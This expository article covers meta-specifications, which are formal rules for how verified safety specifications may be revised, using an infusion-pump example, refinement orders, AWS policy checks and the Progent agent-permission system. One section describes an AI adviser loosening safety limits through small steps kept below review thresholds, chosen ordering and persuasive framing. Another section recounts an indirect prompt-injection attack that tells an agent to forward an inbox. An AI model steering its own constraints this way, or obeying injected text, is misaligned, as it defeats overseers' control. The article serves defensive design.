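# Meta-specifications: formal rules for how a verified safety specification may change

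## Why a verified specification needs rules about its own revision

A safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviours a system may show. A meta-specification is a formal rule about how that specification may change. It defines which sequences of specifications people may put in force over time. The idea grew out of guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches in which developers aim to prove that an AI system is safe instead of relying on tests. Such a proof covers the specification the developers used at the time. If they later revise the specification, the old proof does not show whether the new version still protects people.

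### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach by three components. The world model describes mathematically the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not. The argument for this approach is that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. OpenAI and outside testers spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

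The formal definition has four parts: a policy π (the rule by which the AI system picks actions from what it has observed), a world model m, a specification ψ and a verifier V. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in some permissible set. In the simplest case, ψ is 1 if the policy meets the requirements and 0 otherwise, and only 1 is permissible. The definition takes ψ as given and does not include earlier or later versions of it.

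The guarantee depends on both the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of making specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Nobody can write a level-7 specification today. Real specifications have gaps, and people who find them will want to revise the specification. One suggested safeguard is to deploy a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. This renews the proof but doesn't control changes to the specification, so anyone who relaxes the specification between periods makes the next check easier to pass.

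The same limit applies to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, in which Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) develop guaranteed-safe AI for agents that act through software tools, for instance to make bookings or payments. Before a tool call can run, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the call preserves the clauses of an agreed contract, and a program called the Airlock executes only the calls whose proofs pass the check. Using Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they prove that the clauses hold at every instant even for a malicious agent, given stated assumptions about the checker, the tools and the way calls execute. They acknowledge that the clauses may leave out something important. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match, so every accepted call could satisfy the clauses and the trip still be useless. Enforcing a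 contract does not fix flaws in its clauses, whether they were there from the start or introduced by a later amendment.

### The infusion pump

Consider a pump that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, with an AI system in control of the flow. (The figures are for illustration and carry no clinical weight.) Its first specification, S0, has two requirements:

- The rate never exceeds 10 ml/h.
- When the patient's blood pressure falls below 60 mmHg, the pump stops within 5 seconds.

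The verifier checks the controller on the assumption that the pressure sensor reads within 2 mmHg of the true pressure. A true pressure of 59 can then read as 61, so a controller that waits for a reading below 60 to stop the pump fails verification, while one that stops it in time at any reading below 62 passes. If the sensor later degrades to an error of 4 mmHg, a true 59 can read as 63 and the pump keeps running. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a more accurate sensor than the pump now has.

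Comparing the sensor with another sensor can reveal a failure of the world model, but trouble with the specification can be much harder to notice. Suppose that clinicians find a limit of 10 ml/h too restrictive for some patients, and the hospital's safety committee approves an increase of 5%. The new version, S1, has a limit of 10.5 ml/h. If the committee keeps approving 5% increases every few months, the limit reaches about 12.8 ml/h after five increases, 16.3 after ten and 20.8 after fifteen. The committee has then more than doubled the limit, although it would have rejected a proposal to double it in one step. This is called drift, a large change from the baseline (here S0) that builds up through individually accepted revisions.

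The verifier offers no protection here, because it checks only whether the controller meets the specification, not whether the specification is safe for the patient. Each new version allows everything its predecessor allowed and more, so a verified controller still passes. A controller that provably stays under 10 ml/h also stays under 10.5 and under 20.8, and the original proof carries over to all fifteen successors as long as the world model stays the same.

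S0 may still need to change, because 10 ml/h may have been the wrong number to begin with, and even a right number can become outdated. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) gives the example of a clinical-alarm monitor with a rule that staff must document an intervention within a set time after an alert for low blood oxygen. The rule's author assumed a particular patient population, staffing level and sensor configuration. When those change, violations accumulate, and the monitor's output alone doesn't show whether the rule is outdated or care has worsened. Someone has to investigate, and sometimes the right response is to change the rule.

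### When an AI system takes part in the revision

Well-meaning committees can cause this kind of drift without any AI beyond the controller. It is more worrying now because the field plans to use AI to help write and revise specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones and generate cases on which two candidates differ. ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, envisages AI assistants that help people write and review safety specifications. The second version of its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes a toolkit with which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified artifacts very quickly. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want humans to write the specifications, but with help from artificial general intelligence (AGI).

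Much of this help would be welcome. A committee considering the eighth increase would benefit from seeing a simulated patient who is safe under S7 but in danger under S8. But the same assistant may have something to gain from the outcome. Lanotte points out that a learner that can freely change its own specification may eliminate violations by weakening the property it violates. For example, a pump controller rewarded in training for rarely reaching its limit can either learn to dose better or get the limit raised, and getting the limit raised is probably less work.

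This can happen without a scheming AI. In Lanotte's experiments, the proposer is a small model, trained on synthetic tasks and then frozen, that ranks candidate revisions by their predicted overall performance. It never receives the success rate on the cases the designer wants to protect. This setup was enough to produce revisions that looked good in aggregate but failed on those cases.

A more capable proposer, or one that advises the people who approve revisions, controls the size of each step, among other things. If the hospital sends any change above 5% to outside experts, the proposer can request exactly 5% every time, and the experts will never review the changes.

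The order of the steps matters too. The amount of drug delivered after the pressure drops depends on the rate multiplied by the stopping time. While the rate limit is 10 ml/h, an adviser can argue that allowing 10 seconds to stop instead of 5 makes a negligible difference, since it adds only about 0.014 ml of drug. Once the committee has agreed, the adviser can propose a higher rate limit and treat the 10 seconds as settled. At 20.8 ml/h, the pump could then deliver about four times as much drug after the pressure drop as S0 allowed, although no single proposal was for a fourfold increase.

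The adviser can also influence reviewers by how it frames its proposals. It can compare each version only with its immediate predecessor and not with S0. It can submit a proposal in the week after a run of nuisance alarms, or describe an increase as restoring a margin. Every statement in every proposal may be true. Even a careful reviewer who considers the proposals one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because the problem is in the sequence.

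One could reply that the hospital should simply appoint a reviewer who reads the whole history. That would help, and for a slow-moving pump committee it might be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that it is enough against very capable systems, which they expect to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI*, a later essay, goes further and calls keeping humans in the loop ineffective and potentially dangerous: people think too slowly, take in too little information, and become targets once their approval is worth having. The essay's alternative is for humans to define the loop, by writing constraints that machines then enforce. But people who can define the loop can also redefine it. Under that arrangement the pressure moves from the approval of actions to the approval of revisions, where a single success is worth more to the AI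 system because it covers every later action. A rule about revisions that people fix in advance gives them something to hold on to that does not depend on how persuasive the latest proposal is. (The people with the power to change that rule remain open to persuasion.)

### Conditions on versions, on steps and on histories

The version history is the sequence S0, S1, …, Sn of specifications that have been in force. A meta-specification is a predicate M that is either true or false of each finite history. A trusted component, called the governor following Lanotte, enforces M. When someone proposes a new version S′, the governor evaluates M(S0, …, Sn, S′). If the result is true, S′ may come into force as Sn+1; otherwise, Sn stays in force. The result does not depend on who proposed S′ or how good their argument was.

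The governor's check is separate from verification, and a new version needs to pass both. If the limit rises from 10 to 10.5 ml/h, the current controller automatically passes verification, but the change may fail the governor's check. A cut to 8 ml/h may pass that check, but the current controller sometimes pumps at 9, so it fails verification and needs replacing.

The conditions that make up a meta-specification differ in how much of the history they involve.

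A condition on each version has the form "P(Si) for every i". For the pump, such a rule could require every version to contain a rate limit of 15 ml/h or less. The eighth increase brings the limit to about 14.8 ml/h and the ninth would bring it to 15.5, so the governor rejects the ninth. The rule works if somebody knew at the outset that 15 ml/h was the right maximum.

A step condition compares each version of the specification with the next and has the form "Q(Si, Si+1) for every i". One example is a rule that no revision may raise the rate limit by more than 5%. This rule allows all fifteen increases and any number after them. It also does not limit the speed of change, since it allows three revisions in a week. A much stricter step condition is that no revision may loosen the limit at all, which would rule out the first increase.

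A condition on the whole history can depend on everything that has happened since S0. Suppose the rate limit may rise at most three times in the pump's lifetime. The governor then accepts the first three increases, up to about 11.6 ml/h, and refuses the fourth, to about 12.2. It cannot detect the breach by checking 12.2 alone or comparing it with 11.6, so it must store the history itself or have access to a trustworthy record.

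The boundaries between these kinds of rules are not firm. "Never more than 50% above S0" is equivalent to the 15 ml/h rule, even though it refers to history, because S0 does not change. If every version carries a counter of past increases, the three-increase rule splits into a step condition (the counter goes up by one with each increase and never goes down) and a version condition (the counter is at most three). The practical question is how much of the past the governor must store and who could tamper with it. All of these rules also take S0 as their starting point, so if S0 was unsafe, a history that follows every rule can leave the specification unsafe.

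### Provable meta-contracts

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call formal rules over formal rules "provable meta-contracts". The idea starts from provable contracts, in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a formal specification before allowing it. Provable contracts generalise smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically, to things like drones, graphics processors and DNA synthesis machines. In the mechanism described in Omohundro's essay, a participant submits an action with a proof that it meets the contract, and the action goes ahead only if the proof is valid. The proof checker can be small, which makes it easier to trust. Omohundro mentions a 708-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics.

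A provable meta-contract sets formal constraints on how other provable contracts can be created or modified. Tegmark and Omohundro want them because contracts will need updating when conditions change. Their examples are a voting procedure for updating a contract, a requirement that contracts obey local laws, and, at the highest level, basic human values that every contract must satisfy.

The requirements to obey local law and basic values apply to each version of the contract, while the voting procedure applies to each step and governs only how people make a change, not its content. The procedure would not help in the pump example, where the committee had already approved all fifteen increases. None of the three examples limits how far a contract may move over many updates, although the paper also suggests a "constitution", which presumably could if suitably written.

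Both texts state the idea without developing it. The 2023 paper defines meta-contracts and gives a few examples and a remark about updating, but its closing list of thirteen research challenges omits them. The later essay gives them one sentence. Neither text supplies a formal language for rules about histories, a way to decide whether one contract is looser than another, or a worked meta-contract. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose formal definition has no counterpart to the meta-contract.

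Work on the lower level has since moved ahead. Ciliberto and colleagues have a mechanised construction for one agent under one contract, which is close to what a provable contract was meant to be. Lanotte's governor is a construction for the upper level, but it handles only a narrow class of specifications, those requiring that when one thing happens, another follows within a set time and with at least a set probability.

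## When one version of a specification is tighter than another

A higher rate limit obviously makes the pump's specification less strict. Other revisions are harder to classify, and the amount of text they add doesn't reliably show whether they make the specification stricter. If a rule about revisions refers to strictness, the governor needs a definition of it that a program can check.

### Inclusion of allowed behaviours

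A behaviour is a complete record of one run of the pump. It contains the flow rate and blood pressure at every moment, along with anything else that appears in some version of the specification, such as the patient's heart rate or weight. A specification S corresponds to the set of behaviours it allows. A version S′ is tighter than S if S′ ⊆ S, meaning that S allows everything S′ allows. The two sets may be equal, for example when a revision only rewords a clause. If S also allows something that S′ forbids, S′ is strictly tighter.

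For specifications written as logical formulas, inclusion is the same as entailment, meaning that every behaviour that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) uses this definition for linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "whenever the pressure drops, the pump eventually stops". A controller whose behaviours all lie in S′ also meets every looser version, which is why the proof for S0 remained valid through all fifteen increases in the rate limit.

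Bayat and Jungers need the definition because they use a language model to translate English requirements into LTL, and repeated translations of one requirement can disagree. They join the most frequent translations with "and" and build a controller for the result. Each added formula tightens the combination, which can only help it entail what the user meant. But there may then be no controller that can satisfy the combination, and if the formulas contradict each other, no behaviour satisfies it. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a contradictory specification counts as the tightest possible.

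Even without an outright contradiction, a revision can make the pump's specification impossible to implement. Suppose a revision adds to S0 a minimum flow of 2 ml/h at all times. Some behaviours still satisfy both the minimum flow and the emergency stop, namely those in which the patient's pressure never drops. But the controller can't prevent a drop, so no controller can guarantee both. The revision is still a tightening, and only verification would expose the problem.

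Inclusion is transitive, so if S2 ⊆ S1 and S1 ⊆ S0, then S2 ⊆ S0. However many times the committee tightens the specification, it can't end up with a looser version than it started with. Rules that permit only tightening depend on this. The relation "at most 5% higher than" is not transitive. For example, 10.5 is at most 5% above 10, and 11.025 is at most 5% above 10.5, but 11.025 is more than 5% above 10. Fifteen increases of 5% could therefore double the limit.

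Inclusion is only a partial order, so some versions are incomparable, meaning each allows something the other forbids. This is common once a specification has several limits. Suppose two versions each contain k independent numerical limits, drawn at random. They are comparable only if one version has the lower number in all k places, which happens with probability 2/2ᵏ. Half of all pairs are comparable when there are two limits, but only about one in 500 when there are ten. Real revisions are not random, and many change a single number, which leaves the two versions comparable. But a revision that raises some limits and lowers others produces a version that is incomparable with its predecessor.

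### Specifications with assumptions

Many specifications apply only under stated conditions. An assume-guarantee contract separates these conditions from what the system must guarantee. It is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours that meet the assumptions about the environment and G is the set that meet the guarantees. A system implements the contract if it meets the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions.

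Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, set out when a contract C′ = (A′, G′) is a refinement of C, which is the usual name for "tighter" in this setting. Every implementation of C′ must also implement C, and C′ must accept every environment that C accepts. This holds when

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

So the tighter contract assumes no more and guarantees no less.

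The condition applies to contracts in saturated form. Saturating a contract replaces G with G ∪ ¬A, which also allows every behaviour that violates the assumptions. This doesn't change which systems implement the contract, because the contract never restricted those behaviours. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof that the simple condition on A and G agrees with the general definition of refinement.

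Suppose the committee adds to S0 the assumption that the patient weighs at least 40 kg and changes nothing else. The saturated guarantee becomes "the rate stays at or below 10 ml/h and the pump stops within 5 seconds of a pressure drop, or the patient weighs less than 40 kg". A pump that gives a 25 kg child 50 ml/h and keeps running when the child's blood pressure drops now complies. The revision loosens the specification, even though it keeps both original requirements word for word.

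Suppose someone notices, and the next version drops the assumption, restores the stopping rule for everyone and limits patients under 40 kg to 12 ml/h. This version is tighter than its predecessor, which had no limit for those patients. Anyone who compares only these two versions will see an improvement, but the new one is still looser than S0, which limited the same patients to 10 ml/h.

Refinement also carries over when the contracts for a system's parts are combined. According to *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), if contract A refines B and contract C refines D, then A and C combined refine B and D combined. If the hospital has one contract for the pump and another for the pressure monitor, tightening the pump's contract can't loosen the combined contract.

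### Five revisions of the pump's specification

Each revision in the table starts from S0 (at most 10 ml/h, and a stop within 5 seconds once the pressure is below 60).

| Revision | Compared with S0 | Behaviour that shows the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The rate limit falls to 8 ml/h. | Tighter | S0 allows 9 ml/h; the revision forbids it. |
| The stopping deadline rises to 10 seconds. | Looser | The pump stops 7 seconds after the pressure drops. |
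| The pump must stop only if the pressure is below 60 and the heart rate is above 100. | Looser | The pressure is 55, the heart rate is 80 and the pump keeps running. |
| The specification assumes a patient of at least 40 kg. | Looser | A 25 kg patient receives 50 ml/h. |
| The rate limit rises to 12 ml/h and the deadline falls to 3 seconds. | Incomparable | The revision allows 11 ml/h, which S0 forbids. S0 allows a stop after 4 seconds, which the revision forbids. |

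The heart-rate condition and the weight assumption both add text but loosen the specification. Adding a condition to P weakens a requirement of the form "if P, then Q", because the requirement then applies in fewer cases, while adding a condition to Q strengthens it. A reviewer who sees only insertions in the marked-up draft could easily mistake either change for extra caution.

The last revision allows a higher rate but requires a faster stop. The committee may have good reasons for this trade, but the order can't be used to decide whether it is worth making. The order does provide a compromise that is tighter than both versions, because any two contracts have a loosest common refinement, which Incer and colleagues write as (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′). Here it is a limit of 10 ml/h with a deadline of 3 seconds. The committee could adopt that without loosening anything, though it would lose the higher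 rate it wanted.

### Comparing named properties and probabilities

Sometimes the governor needs to compare versions only on certain properties. One way is to reduce each behaviour to the quantity of interest and compare the resulting sets of values. Two versions that are incomparable as wholes can be comparable on each property that people care about. For example, the trade in the table loosens the limit on the maximum rate, since S0 permits values up to 10 ml/h and the revision permits values up to 12. It tightens the limit on the amount of drug delivered after a pressure drop, from about 0.014 ml (10 ml/h for 5 seconds) to 0.010 ml (12 ml/h for 3 seconds).

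The choice of properties matters a great deal, because this kind of comparison misses any loosening that the properties don't cover. It can also miss a loosening if a property is too coarse. Suppose one version limits the rate to 10 ml/h by day and 5 ml/h by night, and a revision applies the daytime limit at all hours. Comparing the highest permitted rate would not reveal the change, because it is 10 ml/h in both versions.

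A probabilistic requirement allows or forbids whole systems instead of individual behaviours, because a single run doesn't have a probability of success. Suppose the requirement is that the pump stops within 5 seconds with probability at least 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.999 tightens the requirement, because every pump that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. Shortening the deadline while keeping the same threshold also tightens it.

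If a revision tightens the deadline but loosens the probability threshold, or the reverse, the two versions may be incomparable. For example, one version might require a pump to stop "within 5 seconds with probability at least 0.99" and the other "within 10 seconds with probability at least 0.999". A pump that always takes 8 seconds to stop meets only the 10-second requirement. A pump that stops within 5 seconds 99.5% of the time and otherwise never stops meets only the 5-second requirement. For the timed, probabilistic requirements that Lanotte's governor handles, a revision that keeps the events the same is a tightening if it doesn't lengthen the deadline or lower the probability.

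### How a program makes the comparison, and what it costs

To test whether S′ is tighter than S, a program searches for a behaviour that S′ allows and S forbids. It uses a solver to check whether the formula φ′ ∧ ¬φ is satisfiable, where φ′ and φ are the new and old specifications. If no such behaviour exists, S′ is tighter. Otherwise, the solver can return one as a counterexample, such as a run at 10.2 ml/h for the increase from 10 to 10.5 ml/h. A second search, for a behaviour that S allows and S′ forbids, then shows whether the versions are equivalent, strictly ordered or incomparable.

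How hard it is to compare two versions depends on the language of the specification. For propositional logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not", deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, though modern solvers handle many large instances quickly. For LTL, *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) reports that satisfiability is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which operators the formulas may use. With the full set of operators, both satisfiability and comparing two versions are PSPACE-complete, so a program can compare them using polynomial memory but may need exponential time.

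The pump also has a deadline in seconds, which plain LTL cannot express directly. Metric temporal logic adds such time bounds. Ouaknine and Worrell's *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* explains that satisfiability in this logic is undecidable when time is continuous and formulas describe the system's state at every instant. This is because exact delays, such as "exactly one second later", let a formula encode the computation of a Turing machine. If specifications use only intervals of nonzero width, such as "within 5 seconds", or count time in discrete ticks, the problem is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so the worst case needs exponential memory. The pump's deadline falls in this decidable group.

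Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid in full first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects in an unlimited domain. Validity is even harder to decide in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a standard language for probability thresholds. Whether it could be decided was an open question for 30 years, until Chodil and Kučera (2025) proved in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* that satisfiability and validity are both highly undecidable, meaning that even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not decide them. Their proof encodes the runs of a simple counter machine in a formula and stores each counter's value as a pair of probabilities. A program that could compare any two PCTL specifications would also have to decide validity, because a formula is valid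 exactly when "true" entails it. If the specification uses only the thresholds "zero", "above zero", "below one" and "one", validity becomes decidable in exponential time.

Undecidability means that no program can correctly compare every pair of versions, but some pairs are still easy to compare. For example, raising a threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 in an otherwise identical requirement is a tightening in any logic. Designers can therefore keep comparisons feasible by choosing a restricted specification language from the start or by limiting the kinds of revisions allowed.

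### Behavioural subtyping

A version of this problem arises in object-oriented programming, where a program written for one type of object may receive an object of a subtype instead. In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing proposed that for the program to keep working, any property provable about objects of the original type should also hold for objects of the subtype.

Liskov and Wing ensure this by comparing what the methods do, because matching method names and argument types is not enough. Stacks and queues may both have methods for adding and removing an element, but a program that relies on getting the newest element back will fail if it is given a queue. As with contracts, a subtype's method must work in every situation where the original worked, and its result must satisfy everything the original guaranteed. A stack can stand in for a bag, whose removal method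 may return any element, because returning the newest element is one of the things a bag may do.

They also add constraints on an object's history, which relate an earlier state of the object to a later one. Their example is a "fat set", which has a method to insert elements but none to delete them, so every element in an earlier state is also in every later state. A subtype's constraint must imply the original's. Otherwise, a subtype could add a delete method. One user's program might never call it, but a second user sharing the same object could call it and remove elements that the first user relied on.

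If versions of a specification take the place of states, a history constraint becomes a rule about pairs of versions. Liskov and Wing apply the constraint to every pair of earlier and later states, not only adjacent ones. For a transitive relation such as inclusion, checking adjacent versions is enough. The 5% rule is not transitive, so checking every pair is much stricter. If no version may exceed any earlier version by more than 5%, the committee can raise the limit from 10 to 10.5 ml/h, but a second 5% increase, to 11.025 ml/h, fails because it is more than 5% above the limit in S0.

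The analogy has limits. Liskov and Wing consider only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, and leave out requirements that something good eventually happens. Users can rely only on what the constraint states explicitly, so its author must foresee which aspects of the history will matter.

### Amazon's check for new access

Amazon Web Services (AWS) compares revised rules with old ones on a very large scale. Its customers write access policies that determine who may do what with which files and other resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, the tool that compares these policies. Zelkova translates each policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy grants, then uses solvers to test whether one formula implies the other. It reports "less permissive",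 "more permissive", "equivalent" or "incomparable", or "unknown" if the solvers run out of time.

The underlying problem is PSPACE-complete because policies can contain wildcards, but Zelkova took at most 160 milliseconds on 99% of a million randomly selected questions. High worst-case complexity alone is therefore not a reason to avoid comparing specifications. Access policies are an easier case than the pump, though, because they classify single requests rather than behaviours over time.

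An example from Cedar, a newer AWS policy language, shows why policies should be compared by meaning, not text. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing policy that lets users see their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which blocks access to private files. Together they look equivalent to the original, but the comparison shows that they are stricter, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. The tool reports results separately for each kind of action, so a developer can see that viewing has become stricter even if another action has become laxer.

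Zelkova can also use a comparison to check a single property. The user writes a boundary policy that restricts one action and allows all others. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that wants files to be readable only from its own network. If a policy is no more permissive than the boundary, it has the property, regardless of what other actions it allows. For the pump, the boundary would be "at most 15 ml/h, with everything else allowed".

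AWS offers the comparison to customers as a check for new access. In the web console, the check compares the edited policy with its predecessor, the existing version, according to AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documents a programming interface in which the caller supplies both policies and can use a chosen reference policy instead of the predecessor.

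The choice of reference version matters when people approve a change despite a warning. In the console, the check is an optional step. If the pump committee used it that way, it would get a warning about the increase to 10.5 ml/h but could still approve it. The version allowing 10.5 ml/h would then become the existing version, and each later check would report only the latest 5% increase. If S0 were the reference, the fifteenth check could return a run at 20 ml/h as an example of what S0 forbids.

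According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check fails when the solvers can't determine whether a policy grants new access. This causes some false alarms, but an undecided policy never passes. A governor could also treat undecided comparisons as failures.

The comparison program also has to be correct, since an error in translating a specification into logic could let a looser version through unnoticed. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) addresses this for Cedar with machine-checked proofs that an analysis neither misses violations nor reports false ones. The framework also turns the solver's output into a concrete request that violates the property. Modelling and verifying five analyses took one working day, and on example applications the solver took less than 40 milliseconds per query. Cedar's designers had made such analysis easier by restricting the language so that solvers can always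 decide these questions.

Even a correct comparison covers only the documents included in it. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) gives the example of a user in one account who wants to read a file in another account. The file's policy grants access to the user's account as a whole, and a policy in that account passes the permission on to the user. Together the policies allow the request, but analyzing the file's policy alone would not show that this user has permission. Combining the separate results with "and" or "or" doesn't give the right answer either, so the analysis has to model how permission passes from one policy to the next. If a hospital kept the pump's limits in one document and its emergency overrides in another, the governor would also have to compare what the two allow together.

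## Rules that let revisions only tighten

The most direct protection against drift is to forbid every loosening. Under a monotonicity requirement, the governor admits a new version only if it is at least as tight as the version in force:

Si+1 ⊆ Si for every i.

A tighten-only rule forbids even the first increase in the pump's rate limit. The governor needs very little memory because it compares each proposal only with the current version.

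### The theorem and its premises

If every revision in a history S0, …, Sn meets the monotonicity requirement, then any system verified against Sn also satisfies S0.

Induction on the number of revisions shows that Sn ⊆ S0. With no revisions, this is S0 ⊆ S0, which is always true. Now suppose that Sn ⊆ S0 and the governor admits Sn+1. Then Sn+1 ⊆ Sn, so Sn+1 ⊆ S0. A system verified against the latest version therefore shows only behaviours in S0.

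The same argument applies to any earlier version, not only S0. If the committee adds a restriction after an accident, every later version keeps it. The theorem also covers verifiers that only bound the probability of a violation. If a controller violates Sn with probability at most 0.1%, it violates S0 with probability at most 0.1%, because every behaviour that violates S0 also violates Sn.

These rules assume that the world model stays the same. Suppose a revision lowers the pump's limit to 9 ml/h, and an engineer also changes the assumed sensor error from 2 mmHg to 1 mmHg. The specification is now tighter, but the verifier will pass a controller that stops the pump only at readings below 61. If the sensor's real error is still 2 mmHg, a true pressure of 59 can read as 61 and the pump keeps running. S0 forbade that, and verification in the original world model would have rejected the controller.

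The terms in the specification must also keep their meanings. Suppose a revision lowers a pump's rate limit from 10 ml/h to 9 ml/h, but also changes "rate" from the flow at each moment to the hourly average. Although the limit is lower, the new version allows the pump to deliver 9 ml in one minute, a flow of 540 ml/h, and then nothing for the rest of the hour.

Finally, the comparison must be correct and must cover every document that affects what the pump may do. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for authorising high-risk actions by AI agents, is unusually explicit about such limits. It counts a policy change as non-expanding only relative to one fixed version of a root policy, and any change to the root policy needs a new decision. Its guarantee covers adding rules, but not replacing, deleting, reordering or reinterpreting them.

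### Progent: permissions for AI agents

In AI systems, the rule's most developed use is for the permissions of agents that use software tools. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to Slack. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

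A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to particular tools, depending on the arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P) and an expansion otherwise. This is the inclusion order again, applied to single calls rather than whole runs.

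A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, which the threat model assumes to be honest. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result, so that injected text can't influence the decision. If an update seems necessary, the model then reads the result and drafts a new policy. A solver compares the draft with the current policy, one tool at a time. Changes that narrow the policy take effect at once, while changes that expand it need approval.

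In the example, the first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. Once the agent has read the email, the language model proposes expanding the policy to allow reading recent messages, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. After the agent finds the Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name, a narrowing that needs no approval. If the attacker's text then leads the model to propose allowing email to the outside address, the solver reports an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

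Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of calls open to the agent can't grow without explicit approval. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has completely fooled the language model, because the comparison doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Under the formal definition and algorithm in *Progent*, an update is a narrowing only if the new permissions are a subset of the current ones. A policy that is incomparable with its predecessor is therefore an expansion and needs approval, as when permission to message Alice is replaced with permission to message Bob. By the same standard, the pump revision that allows 12 ml/h but requires a stop within 3 seconds would need approval. The paper's overview is less strict. It describes an expansion as a strictly larger set of calls and treats every other update as a narrowing, which, read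 literally, would let a policy swap one permission for another without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

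These figures are evidence for Progent as a whole, but not for the monotonicity rule. The experimenters simulated a careless user by accepting every expansion, so the rule never blocked an update. The improvement came from a language model that wrote mostly sensible policies and from strict enforcement of those policies. The initial policy, without updates, had already reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave a slightly lower rate than accepting them all. The rate was 0% with a human reviewer, but the test assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never approve a malicious recipient.

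On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so an approver would have had few decisions to make under the rule. The share might be higher elsewhere, because a separate fixed policy in this test already allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools, and the agent never had to ask for them.

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) classifies 22 defences for AI agents by the source of their guarantees and separates two parts of Progent. A theorem supports monotonic confinement, while the permission policy itself is a rule set by a designer. The theorem ensures that a policy won't become more permissive unnoticed, but one that was too permissive at the start can stay that way.

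The code that enforces a policy could also be wrong. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, finds 11 systems whose policies are somewhat formal, but none of them has verified enforcement. Only six of the reviewed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In the others, users may be unable to tighten a policy after setting it.

### Verified upgrades of smart contracts

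The same problem arises with smart contracts, since users entrust money to a program that its maintainers may later want to replace. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, the code of a deployed contract can't change. Developers work around this with a proxy, a fixed contract that holds the data and forwards each call to another contract containing the current code. They upgrade by pointing the proxy at new code, and the proxy itself doesn't limit what that code does.

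*Specification is Law*, by Antonino, Ferreira and colleagues, adds a trusted deployer, an off-chain service that alone can redirect the proxy. The deployer redirects it only after a verifier has shown that the new code meets the contract's formal specification. The specification consists of invariants, which every public function must preserve, and postconditions, which must hold after each successful call. It never changes, so S0 = S1 = … = Sn. This is the strictest possible monotonicity rule, and developers can still repair or speed up the code.

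Antonino and colleagues ran the framework on 68 commits from real projects that implement three Ethereum standards, and it rejected 20. In a special case, one rejected version let an account spend another account's tokens without reducing its spending allowance. At least one rejection occurred only because the verifier reached no conclusion. For ERC20, the most widely studied standard, each successful check took less than 10 seconds. The experiment shows that a fixed specification can catch faulty upgrades, but it didn't test revisions of the specification.

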